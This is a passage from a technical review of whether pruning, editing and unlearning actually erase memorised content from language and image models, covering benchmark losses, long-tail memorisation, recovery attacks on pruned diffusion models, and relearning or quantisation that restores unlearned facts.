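| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |

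Perplexity is a misleading measure of the damage from these two edits. The K-FAC version had slightly lower (better) perplexity than the BalancedSubnet version, but it scored 16 points lower on GSM8K and 18 points lower on PopQA. It also suppressed far more of the memorised quotes, so suppressing memorised text that broadly may also cause some loss of facts.

An average over tasks can hide losses too. BIG-Bench Hard combines 27 tasks, and the K-FAC edit lowered the average by only 2.4 points. But accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% at counting objects and from 29.2% to 11.6% at multi-step arithmetic. The other 25 tasks fell by an average of 1.0 point.

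On one of those tasks, working out whether a logical expression is true, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. The scores suggest that the task has 250 questions, in which case the gain is only about 12 questions. Merullo and colleagues publish one corrected answer. In it, the edited model still treats "False or not True" as true, as the original did, and gets the right answer only because a later step hides the mistake. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the edit improved reasoning.

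The edit seems to harm recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. Accuracy barely changed for common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original level for the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest types. The ranking by frequency is rough, partly because it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. Still, the result fits the averaging argument, under which the edit should tend to spare facts that appear in many documents.

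### Is arithmetic memorised?

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate precisely using directions in weight space that it uses for little else. In the edited layers, two-digit sums and memorised passages both activated the low-curvature components more strongly, relative to the high-curvature ones, than ordinary text did. This helps explain why the edit hurt arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the model had memorised the sums, because both explanations predict the same pattern.

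The problem seems to be with calculation itself. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

Small losses in accuracy can compound over the steps of a word problem, as they do in recitation. If each GSM8K problem took five calculations and every wrong answer came from a calculation error, the drop from 67.5% to 44.7% would mean that accuracy per calculation fell only from about 92% to 85%. But the edited model also got much worse at single two-digit sums, so compounding can't fully explain the drop.

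Arithmetic might also be so fragile that any damage to the model hurts it first. The evidence is mixed. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by about as much as K-FAC but lowered accuracy at multi-step arithmetic by only 2 points, which suggests that arithmetic depends especially on the components K-FAC removes. However, BalancedSubnet lowered accuracy at counting objects by 16.8 points. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained further after losing whole layers recovered more readily at classification than at reasoning that requires a written answer. The paper links this gap to lasting losses in arithmetic and bracket tracking, so arithmetic is vulnerable to at least one other kind of damage.

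Memorising the sums would take little room. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and each total takes less than 8 bits to store. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, about 18,000 of the model's 7 billion weights could hold them all. OLMo-2's training data is public, so researchers could check whether the edit reduces accuracy as much on sums that never appear in the data as on equally long sums that do. The model can't have memorised a sum it never saw, so an equal drop would probably mean the edit had damaged a general method of calculation.

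A general method can depend on low-curvature directions if few training examples use it. Doshi and colleagues trained their small network only on modular addition, and the neurons that did the adding were critical. A language model needs addition for only a small share of its text, so the directions it uses for addition may have as little effect on the average loss as those it uses for a memorised passage. Measuring curvature on text with much more arithmetic could test this. The directions used for addition should then move up the ranking, and the edit would keep them.

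### Rare cases that have to be memorised

Feldman gives a more general reason why removing memorised content can do harm. Many datasets have a "long tail" of subtypes that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. In his model, these subtypes differ so much from one another that a network can't classify one accurately unless it has seen an example of it.

Suppose 10,000 subtypes each account for one image in 50,000, so together they make up 20% of all images. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 3,680 of these subtypes will appear exactly once. If the network doesn't memorise those single examples, it will misclassify new images of the same subtypes, which make up 7.4% of all new images.

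Other training images are unique because they are mislabelled or bizarre, and the training procedure can't reliably tell them from useful rare examples. Memorising a bizarre image does little harm, since few new images resemble it, while failing to memorise a useful one lowers accuracy, so memorising both is usually best. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. It also notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

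Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by estimating the influence of each training image $i$ on each test image $(x'_j,y'_j)$:

$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j].$$

A training image's influence on a test image is calculated like the memorisation score, but with the test image in place of the training image as the one being classified. In CIFAR-100, there were 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. These pairs included 888 different test images, of which 774 depended this strongly on only one training image.

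They then trained networks without the training images in these pairs, which were at most 2% of the training set. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, a drop that accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Memorising these training images therefore helped mainly with the few test images that resembled them.

Part of the benefit comes from a flaw in the dataset, since CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. But over 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked similar without being from the same set. The experiment left images out of training, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing them from a network that has already learned them.

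Feldman and Zhang expect limits on memorisation to harm under-represented groups more than others, because a network has fewer other examples of these groups to learn from. This fits the finding by Hooker and colleagues that pruning mostly affects atypical images. The harm may also be wider. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

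Removing memorised noise has the opposite effect. The vision transformer trained with random labels became more accurate on new images after the K-FAC edit. Whether removal helps or hurts depends on how much of the memorised content is wrong. Curvature is a poor guide to this, since correct and wrong labels can both affect only a few examples. A useful test would be to apply the same edit to the version trained on correct labels, which would have little noise to remove and more useful content to lose, and measure its accuracy on unusual images.

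### What pruning removed from earlier language models

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found similar losses when they pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion weights without retraining them. The table shows the largest share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original level.

| Task | Weights removed |
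|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, from memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with a supporting text | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with a supporting text | 60% |
| Questions with a text that gives a made-up answer | 70% |
| Learning a simple rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

If the general task is working with information in the prompt, a model can do it without many of the weights it needs to recall facts. This supports the dependence version of the claim, with facts as the memorised content, but it also means that removing those weights loses the facts. Jin and colleagues made one of the rule-learning tasks harder and found the same resistance to pruning, so the tasks probably weren't just too easy to reveal the damage.

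They suggest that each independent fact needs its own parameters, while a small set of parameters can handle learning from the prompt for any task. Their results for smaller models that had never been pruned fit this idea. Going from OPT-30B to OPT-13B lowered accuracy on closed-book questions by more than 5%, but OPT-6.7B was still within 5% of OPT-30B on open-book ones. Pruning can't explain the smaller models' weaker recall, which most likely comes from having less room for facts. The number of weights may matter as much as which ones a pruning method removes.

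Recalling facts also depended more on feed-forward layers than on attention layers in LLaMA-13B. Pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights did. Learning a rule from the prompt depended about equally on both kinds of layer. The K-FAC edit changes only feed-forward weights, which may be one reason it hurts recall.

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, argue that small weights hold knowledge that difficult tasks require. They pruned the smallest weights and compared easier and harder versions of the same task. In one comparison, they made multiple-choice questions harder by raising the number of options from two to four. In another, they varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. With five examples, a model could lose up to 14% of its weights without becoming less accurate, but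 with none it could not.

The comparison between two and four options can exaggerate the effect. Suppose that pruning cuts the share of answers a model knows from 40% to 20%, and that the model guesses the rest. With two options, accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, a relative drop of 14%. With four options, it falls from 55% to 40%, a drop of 27%. Yin and colleagues report relative drops, so the drop on the harder, four-option version would appear almost twice as large, although the model had lost the same knowledge in both cases.

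Their fine-tuning experiments are more convincing. In RoBERTa, an older language model, freezing the small weights while training the rest gave better results than removing the small weights and letting them regrow during training. The original values must therefore have held something useful that this amount of fine-tuning could not restore.

In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that removing part of a model can also improve its recall. They split one weight matrix into components by singular value decomposition and removed the smallest, without further training. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, accuracy on the CounterFact test of facts rose from 13.1% to 24.0%. The gains were largest for facts that were rare in the training data, whereas the K-FAC edit did the most harm to rare facts.

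Sharma and colleagues searched for the layer and number of components that gave the best accuracy on sample questions from each benchmark, while Merullo and colleagues looked for settings that suppressed recitation. GPT-J also had an unusual weakness before the edit, often answering "the" or "of" to questions it got right afterwards. On their own, the small components produced either common words like these or wrong answers of the right type, so removing them probably let the model answer correctly.

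The gain was much smaller in LLaMA-2-7B, from 35.6% to 37.6%, so the method may mainly help models with this weakness. GPT-J's perplexity on its training data also rose slightly, from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0, although it recalled more facts. Small components can evidently contain interference as well as knowledge, and neither a component's size nor the model's perplexity indicates which it contains.

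### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Later studies confirm that models with fewer weights recall fewer facts, but also show large losses in reasoning. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length and found that pruning hurt closed-book knowledge more than quantisation did. The paper also argues that parameter count affects knowledge more than reasoning, because a Qwen model reasoned better than a larger Llama model but did worse on closed-book questions. This is weak evidence about size, since the models come from different families. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) offers broader support from 38 models, in which recall of scholarly references improved with parameter count and with how often a topic appeared in the training data. Larger models mainly improved on rarer topics.

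*UniComp* (2026) seems to contradict Jin and colleagues, but the two studies used different kinds of test. In *UniComp*, after pruning with Wanda, a common method, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 83.66% of its performance on knowledge but only 40.15% on reasoning. The knowledge questions were multiple choice, so the model could recognise answers it might not have been able to produce, and could gain points by guessing. Jin and colleagues required the exact answer. Their prompt-based tasks also needed only a short answer, while reasoning benchmarks often require many correct steps. Pruning may therefore damage both recall and long reasoning while doing less harm to recognition and to short answers based on the prompt.

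A low reasoning score doesn't always mean the model can't solve the problem. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes pruned models that reach the correct answer but keep repeating themselves and never give it as their final answer. The paper counts a response as correct only if it includes a final answer, so these responses count as failures.

The damage also depends on how researchers choose which weights to remove, so a claim that 20% of a model's weights are redundant means little without the selection method. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 43.9% on a set of science questions after the pruning method Wanda removed 20% of its weights. It scored 70.8% when the same share was removed by the paper's own method, which tests the effect of switching off each attention head.

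*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives evidence that facts aren't cleanly separate from other abilities. In three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, pruning the weights responsible for answering trivia questions also reduced the models' ability to produce harmful responses, which fell roughly linearly with factual accuracy. The paper suggests that recalling facts may rely on basic language circuits that other abilities share. This limits the contrast between facts and general abilities in the K-FAC results, because a fact can depend on shared weights as well as on directions used for little else.

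### Why averages miss the loss

In these experiments, the content most at risk is what few training examples use, such as recited passages and rare facts. Arithmetic is probably also at risk, even if the model calculates by a general method. Common facts mostly survive, although the model has to memorise them too. After the K-FAC edit, for example, OLMo-2-7B still completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Defining redundancy by average loss therefore separates rarely used content from widely used content, which only partly matches the distinction between memorised detail and general ability.

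This is also why the damage barely shows in an average. If a fraction $f$ of tokens depends on a skill, and losing the skill raises the loss on each of them by $\delta$, the average loss rises by only $f\delta$. Suppose the answers to sums make up 0.1% of tokens and an edit raises the loss on each by 3. The probability of a correct answer might then fall from 90% to 4.5%, so the model would have almost lost the ability to add. But the average loss would rise by only 0.003, and a perplexity of 19.04 would become 19.10. Overall accuracy has the same problem. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it fell by 2.5 points, while accuracy on the affected 9% of test images fell by 27 points.

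The K-FAC edit makes this problem worse because it removes the directions that matter least to the average loss on a sample of text. Perplexity on similar text measures almost the same average, so it is least likely to detect the damage this edit tends to cause.

A single benchmark can also mislead, especially if developers used it to repair the model. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that pruned models did reasonably well on GSM8K but frequently gave nonsensical answers on other question sets. In most cases, the models had been trained on GSM8K to recover from pruning. A better check would rely on tasks left out of both the edit and the recovery, and report accuracy separately for common and rare facts. Asking the same questions with and without a supporting text would also help to show whether a model had lost the facts or the ability to answer questions.

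## Is the information erased by pruning, or only harder to bring out?

After pruning, an image generator that no longer reproduces a memorised image from its caption can often still produce it from a different input. Language models can likewise regain supposedly unlearned content after a little further training. A fall in copying or recitation is therefore evidence that the content is harder to bring out, but testing whether it is still stored also requires trying to recover it.

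### Three possible outcomes

When memorised content stops appearing after someone removes parameters, there are three possible explanations:

1. The content is gone.
2. The content is intact, but the usual prompt no longer leads to it.
3. The removed parameters held one copy, and other parameters hold a second, so the content was backed up.

Two tiny networks show why it is hard to tell whether pruning has cut one route to the memorised content or removed one of two copies of it. In both networks, prompt A sets the input $x_1$ to 1 and $x_2$ to 0, and prompt B does the reverse. All weights are 1, and an output of 1 represents the memorised content.

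$$y_{\text{one store}}=s\,(g_1x_1+g_2x_2),\qquad y_{\text{two copies}}=s_1x_1+s_2x_2$$

Prompt A gives 0 and prompt B still gives 1 whether we set $g_1$ to zero in the network with one store or $s_1$ to zero in the network with two copies. But the network with one store has a weight, $s$, whose removal makes both prompts give 0, and the network with two copies has no such weight. Trying other prompts can show that content has survived, but to find out whether it survives as a second copy, we have to look for weights that every successful prompt depends on.

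Another test is to retrain the pruned network on the content. If it learns the content faster than a network that never saw the data, something useful must have remained in its weights. Pruning can slow all learning, so researchers should prune the same share of weights from the comparison network. Activations inside the pruned network may also reveal content that never reaches the output.

### A small set of weights shared by many images

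Some captions make Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, reproduce a training image almost exactly. Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, argued that many of these images depend on the same small set of weights. (Their "subspace" is a set of individual weights, not a set of directions that combine weights.) They took 500 such captions and examined the second layer of each feed-forward block in version 1.5 of the model. They scored each weight with Wanda, the pruning method:

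$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert H_j\rVert_2,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $H_j$ holds the activations that reach it across a set of memorised captions. Among the weights leading into each output, they took the top 1% and kept only those that scored higher than they did with an empty caption. They then set these weights to zero.

Chavhan and colleagues repeated the selection with ten random sets of ten captions. Each time, they selected less than 1% of the weights, and the selections overlapped heavily. Pruning based on ten captions also reduced copying for the other 490, with little change in general image quality. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on a dataset in which 100 images each appeared 50 times. By a standard extraction test, the model had memorised eight of these images before pruning and none afterwards.

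The reduction for the other 490 captions is good evidence that different images depend on some of the same weights. The overlap is weaker evidence because the score includes the size of the weight, which is the same for every caption, so large weights tend to rank highly each time. Comparing with an empty caption also doesn't exclude weights that respond to any text. Measuring the overlap between sets of ordinary captions would show how much of it is specific to memorisation. The extraction test generates images from captions, so it can't detect an image that the model still stores but no longer generates from a caption.

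### Bringing the images back

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) looked for other ways to bring out the memorised images after applying Wanda pruning or NeMo. NeMo, an earlier method from Hintersdorf's team, switches off neurons in the layers that feed the text into the image generator. Instead of giving the pruned model a caption, they searched for a list of numbers, like those it normally computes from text, that would make it produce the image again. The search requires a copy of the image and full access to the model, so it is a diagnostic test that an ordinary user could not run.

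An image counted as reproduced if at least one of ten outputs scored above 0.7 on a standard measure of similarity to the original. The table gives the share of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced. FID measures general image quality, and lower is better.

| Model | Original caption | Searched input | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 98% | – | 14.44 |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% | 15.16 |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% | 16.86 |
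| No pruning, images not memorised | 0% | 0–2% | 14.44 |

In version 2.0 of the model, the share rose from 6% to 100% after NeMo and from 0% to 53% after Wanda.

The result for images that were not memorised is essential because a long enough search can make the model draw anything. The input contains 59,136 numbers and the model's compressed version of an image only 16,384, so the input has more than enough room for the whole picture. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the search for 20 times as long, it reproduced all 100 ordinary photographs they tried. They therefore stopped the main search after about a tenth of the effort that such photographs usually required.

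After NeMo, a single step of the search recovered 73% of the memorised images, so the pruning can hardly have erased them. The result for Wanda is less clear, since one step recovered 2% and half the permitted search recovered 49%. Tripling the search recovered 91%, but it also reproduced 25% of the images that the model had not memorised. Wanda evidently made the memorised images harder to recover, though most remained much easier to produce than ordinary photographs.

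Part of that remaining gap could come from the images themselves. The captions known to trigger copying include one for a laptop backpack, and simple product pictures may be easier for the search to reproduce than photographs of everyday scenes. A stronger control would be to run the same search on a model trained without the memorised images and pruned in the same way.

### Were the pruned weights a store or a trigger?

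Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation in these models isn't local. Besides the recovered images, they offer three findings as evidence, but none of the three rules out storage in a small set of parameters.

The search for one memorised image succeeded from all 100 random starting points, and the inputs it found remained widely scattered. Many inputs can therefore trigger the image, but they could all lead to the same place, as prompts A and B do in the network with one store.

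These inputs also produced activations in the pruned layers that differed about as much as those for captions of different memorised images. But the layers that NeMo prunes take the text input directly, so widely scattered inputs will almost automatically produce different activations there. The measurement also covers only the first of the model's many denoising steps, and the activations could become more alike in later ones.

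The third finding is that the pruning methods select different weights for different inputs, even when the image is the same. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both, divided by the number in at least one. For Wanda, it was below 0.6 in most layers. Yet at an overlap of 0.5, each selection shares two thirds of its weights with the other, whereas two random selections of 1% would have an overlap of only about 0.005. The selections are inconsistent but much more similar than chance would produce, though some of the agreement probably arises because the score depends partly on weight size.

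The overlap was about as high between different images as between inputs for the same image. This fits Chavhan and colleagues' claim that memorised images share a set of weights, and counts against the idea that each image has its own.

The recovered images show that the pruned weights were not the only store. The weights NeMo prunes seem to have been part of the trigger, since they lie where text enters the image generator and the image returned almost immediately when the input changed. A compact store could still exist in layers that neither method prunes, and Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only some of the layers.

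Pruning more weights is a more direct test, because it might reach something that all the successful inputs need. The team repeatedly searched for new inputs and used NeMo to prune the weights those inputs relied on, but the model could still produce the images. Raising the share of weights pruned with Wanda from 1% to 10% removed the images but substantially damaged the model's ability to generate pictures. This is a more serious problem for the claim about redundant parameters than the scattered inputs are, because erasing the images took more weights than the model could spare. Pruning a random 10% would show whether general damage alone could remove the images.

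### Fine-tuning the whole generator

Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they changed all the parameters. They searched for inputs that triggered a memorised image, then trained the model to produce similar pictures that were not copies from those inputs. They kept searching for new inputs during training and mixed in ordinary images to preserve quality. After five passes through the data, the search recovered only 2% of the memorised images, and FID improved from 14.44 to 13.61. In version 2.0, it recovered 6%. Training only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computation, did not work.

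The team takes this as evidence that removal requires changes across the whole model. But changing all the weights isn't sufficient, since SISS, which also fine-tunes the full image generator, left 39% of the images recoverable. The variety of inputs used in training may matter more than the number of weights it changes. The success of a global change also doesn't show that the images were stored across the whole model. Boglioni and colleagues found that a language model can stop giving memorised answers even when the changes mostly miss the weights that hold them.

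The model may also have learned to resist this particular search while keeping the images, because training and testing used the same kind of search. Further training on ordinary images raised the recovery rate to only 3%, which is some evidence against this. A stronger test would compare how fast the model relearns the images with how fast a model that never saw them learns them.

### The same outputs from different weights

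An experiment with small language models shows how far a network's outputs can differ from the information stored in its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained two student models to imitate the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

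Both students ended up matching the oracle almost exactly. But when the team trained them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster, while the other learned at about the same speed as the oracle. The students' outputs had been nearly identical before then, so the difference must have come from what remained in the weights. The team found the same pattern when it tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. However, Korean and multiplication are broad abilities, and single memorised passages may behave differently.

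Distillation means training one network to imitate another. In practice, nobody has an oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues applied existing unlearning methods to the original model and distilled the result into a fresh network. This network relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a network trained without the unwanted data. It learns only from the unlearned model's outputs and copies none of its weights, so knowledge that no longer affects those outputs mostly isn't transferred.

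Distilling into a fresh network takes a lot of computation. The team's cheaper version, called UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to discard. With $\alpha=0.2$, every weight keeps 80% of its value. This was enough to slow the relearning of Korean noticeably, but arithmetic required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. Higher values made removal more durable and recovery of the wanted abilities more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a network retrained from scratch on filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computation.

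That is a much smaller saving than the claim about redundant parameters implies. But UNDO damages every weight by the same proportion, and a method that targeted the right weights might save more. Lee and colleagues also used UNDO to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning there too, but general knowledge scores were 4.88% lower.

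### Forgotten facts that return together

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked for forgotten facts inside 398 publicly available models. Developers had trained these models on questions and answers about invented authors, then used one of eight methods to make them unlearn some of the authors. Song and colleagues asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name. When the model didn't give the name, they converted activations from its middle layers into a ranking of possible words and checked whether any part of the name was in the top ten. If $A$ is the share of questions for which it was, their score is

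$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A score of 0 matches a model retrained without the forgotten authors, and 1 matches the model before unlearning. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models had a higher $A$ than the retrained model. Two of the eight methods, IdkNLL and IdkDPO, train a model to answer that it does not know. Their medians were 1.00 and 0.59, so a typical IdkNLL model still stored the names but had learned not to give them.

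The team then fine-tuned some of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. This training included no facts about the other authors, so any that returned must have been in the weights already or been guessable. To account for guessing, the team gave the retrained model the same training. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The score was less closely related to how many facts returned (+0.35), and it predicted which facts would return barely better than chance.

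Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often disables a retrieval pathway shared by many facts, and that training on a few authors can restore it. In that case, most of the facts were still stored, and the model had lost only its usual way of retrieving them.

Some unlearned models resisted recovery, however. The team separately measured how deep the deletion went in each model by copying activations from one model to another. For the unlearning method GradDiff, 80% of the tested facts returned in models with shallow deletion, compared with 2.5% in models with deep deletion. For RMU, the figures were 69.5% and 0%. The same method can therefore either hide facts or apparently erase them, depending on its settings.

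Song and colleagues trained models to lower the score directly. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned rose from 28.3% to 38.7%, so training had hidden the facts from the test without removing them. The image generator that Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned against their own search could have the same problem.

### When relearning misleads

Relearning is weak evidence that a network retained information unless the result is compared with that of a network never trained on the data. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, one relearning method raised accuracy on a removed class from 0% to 32.0%, averaged over ten classes, in networks that had unlearned the class through fine-tuning. The same method reached 32.7% in networks retrained without the class, so the recovery does not show that the unlearned networks still held knowledge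 of it.

Slow relearning can also be misleading, as a study of very small networks shows. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, each of which is true when a particular set of inputs is on. The clauses are directly visible in the first layer's weights. The team then applied gradient ascent, which trains a network to do worse on chosen data, until the network no longer recognised one clause. The weights for that clause barely changed, with a cosine distance from the original pattern of at most 0.002, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated.

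Training on other clauses alone brought the missing clause back within 60 passes in 46% of runs. It never did so in networks distilled without the clause, whose weights were a distance of about 1 from the original. That fits the idea that distillation does not carry the content over. But the distilled networks also failed to relearn the clause when they were trained on it together with the others. They learned it only when trained on it alone, which took a median of 17 passes, compared with 7 after gradient ascent. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the distilled networks' new structure does not easily accommodate extra clauses. A network may therefore relearn slowly because it has trouble adding anything new, as well as because the old content is gone.

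### Rounding that undoes unlearning

Unlearned content can return without any further training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels through methods designed to preserve their other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantisation, and 83% after quantisation to four bits.

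This happened because unlearning had changed the weights very little. Four-bit rounding divides the range from zero to the largest weight into eight steps, so if the largest weight is 0.8, each step is 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.31, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With eight bits, each step is only 0.00625 and the two values remain distinct. *QUAIL* (2026) describes this effect as weights falling into the same "bucket". If weights are spread evenly within the buckets, a change of a fifth of a step leaves 80% of them with the same rounded value as before.

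Rounding uses no information about the forgotten text, so when it brings the knowledge back, that knowledge must still have been in the weights. Failure to recover it by rounding doesn't show that it was erased. *KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method whose effect largely survived both eight-bit and four-bit quantisation, but the content could still be in the weights and be recoverable by another method.

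Quantisation also doesn't help in testing most pruned models. A weight that pruning has set to zero stays zero after rounding, so rounding can't restore a connection that pruning has removed.

### Testing pruned language models for recovery

Head pruning stopped GPT-2-XL from reciting most of its memorised passages, but they may still be stored in the remaining weights. To find out, researchers could briefly train the pruned model on half of the passages and test it on the other half, keeping the pruned heads switched off. As a comparison, they would need to do the same with a pruned model that had never seen any of the passages.

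If the pruned model then recited 60% of the untrained half and the comparison model recited 2%, the heads would mostly have helped retrieve the passages rather than store them. If the figures were 3% and 2%, the pruning might have erased the passages. Training a second GPT-2-XL from scratch would be expensive, but for the invented authors used by Song and colleagues, a model trained without the forgotten ones already exists. Researchers could prune that model and the original in the same way.

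The result would depend on the training text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested whether harmless text could bring back forgotten details about the same kind of invented authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, text with a similar sentence structure restored the forgotten keywords within a few training steps, while text on a related topic restored nothing even after many. A test that used only text on a related topic would have wrongly suggested that the details were gone.

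## Which parameters should be changed to remove information from a trained network?

Anyone removing information from a network has to decide which weights to change. One option is to reset weights that the retained set can spare, as FedMemPrune does. Another is to reset weights that the forget set depends on. The two rules pick the same weight only if it matters to the forget set and not to the retained set:

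| | Retained set needs the weight | Retained set can spare the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set needs it | Shared: critical to the forget set but not redundant. A reset causes forgetting and damages general ability. | Specific: critical to the forget set and redundant for the retained set. A reset causes forgetting at little cost. |
| Forget set can spare it | General: neither rule selects it. A reset would only do damage. | Idle: redundant, but not critical to the forget set. A reset changes little. |

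Suppose a network has 300 shared weights, 20 specific, 280 general and 400 idle, and only the specific weights should be reset. Resetting all the redundant weights changes those 20 but also the 400 idle ones, while resetting all the weights critical to the forget set changes the 20 along with the 300 shared ones.

Changing only redundant weights risks less damage to the network, but it leaves any memorised content in the shared weights. Changing the weights critical to the forget set reaches that content, but the network then needs further training to repair the damage. Which works better therefore depends on how much memorised content the shared weights hold.

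### Resetting what the forget set needs

Deletion by Example Localization (DEL), the method of Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, resets weights critical to the forget set in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set for each weight, multiply it by the weight and ignore the sign.
2. Score each channel by averaging the highest results among its weights.
3. Take the highest-scoring channels until they contain a set share of the network's weights, usually 30%.
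4. Give those weights new random values, then train only them and the final classifier layer on the retained set.

Multiplying the gradient by the weight changes the ranking. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.001. An earlier method, SalUn, ranks weights by gradient alone and would put the smaller weight first.

The team removed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, either half the images from two classes or a random selection from all ten. The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of a retrained network, in percentage points.

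| Method | Two classes: forget set | Two classes: test images | Random: forget set | Random: test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +5.6 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty that shrinks weights | +1.5 | −2.1 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| SalUn, changing 30% of weights | +2.8 | −4.6 | +3.8 | −4.3 |
| DEL, changing 30% of weights | −0.4 | −2.2 | −1.0 | −1.9 |

DEL came closest to the retrained networks on both forget sets, but lost about two points of test accuracy. The true loss is probably larger. The team trained the original networks for 50 passes through the data but the retrained ones for only 20, which may be why simple fine-tuning gave higher test accuracy than retraining.

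DEL's advantage was clearer under a membership inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to infer whether an image was in its training data. For DEL, the share of forgotten images that a confidence-based attack classified as unseen was within 1 percentage point of the share for retrained networks. For fine-tuning with the penalty, the difference was 10.5 points when two classes were forgotten and 4.4 when random images were forgotten.

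### Does it matter which weights DEL picks?

The team also ran a control that Wei and colleagues' experiments lacked. They reset random channels, as many in each layer as DEL would, and trained them in the same way. With about 16% of the weights reset, accuracy on the forget set stayed 8.6 points above the retrained network's, compared with 2.9 points for DEL's choice. DEL's choice of channels therefore helped, although it lowered test accuracy slightly more (by 2.6 points instead of 1.9).

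This doesn't show that DEL finds memorised details, because the result appears to come from the two-class forget set, where the most critical channels may be those that recognise the two classes. Resetting them would lower accuracy on all images of those classes, memorised or not. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because in another of the team's experiments the same selection rule at almost the same budget left accuracy 1.6 points below the retrained network's instead of 2.9 above it.

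Another comparison suggests that many of the chosen weights matter to both the forget set and the rest of the training data. The selection was repeated with gradients from the whole training set, so the choice was not tailored to the forget set. When the forget set was random images, accuracy on those images was then 1.7 points below the retrained network's, compared with 0.7 points when the gradients came from the forget set. Even choosing channels by the size of their weights gave a difference of only 1.3 points. For a random forget set, DEL therefore seems to work largely by disrupting generally important channels and retraining them without the forgotten images. Using the forget set's gradients helped more for the two-class set.

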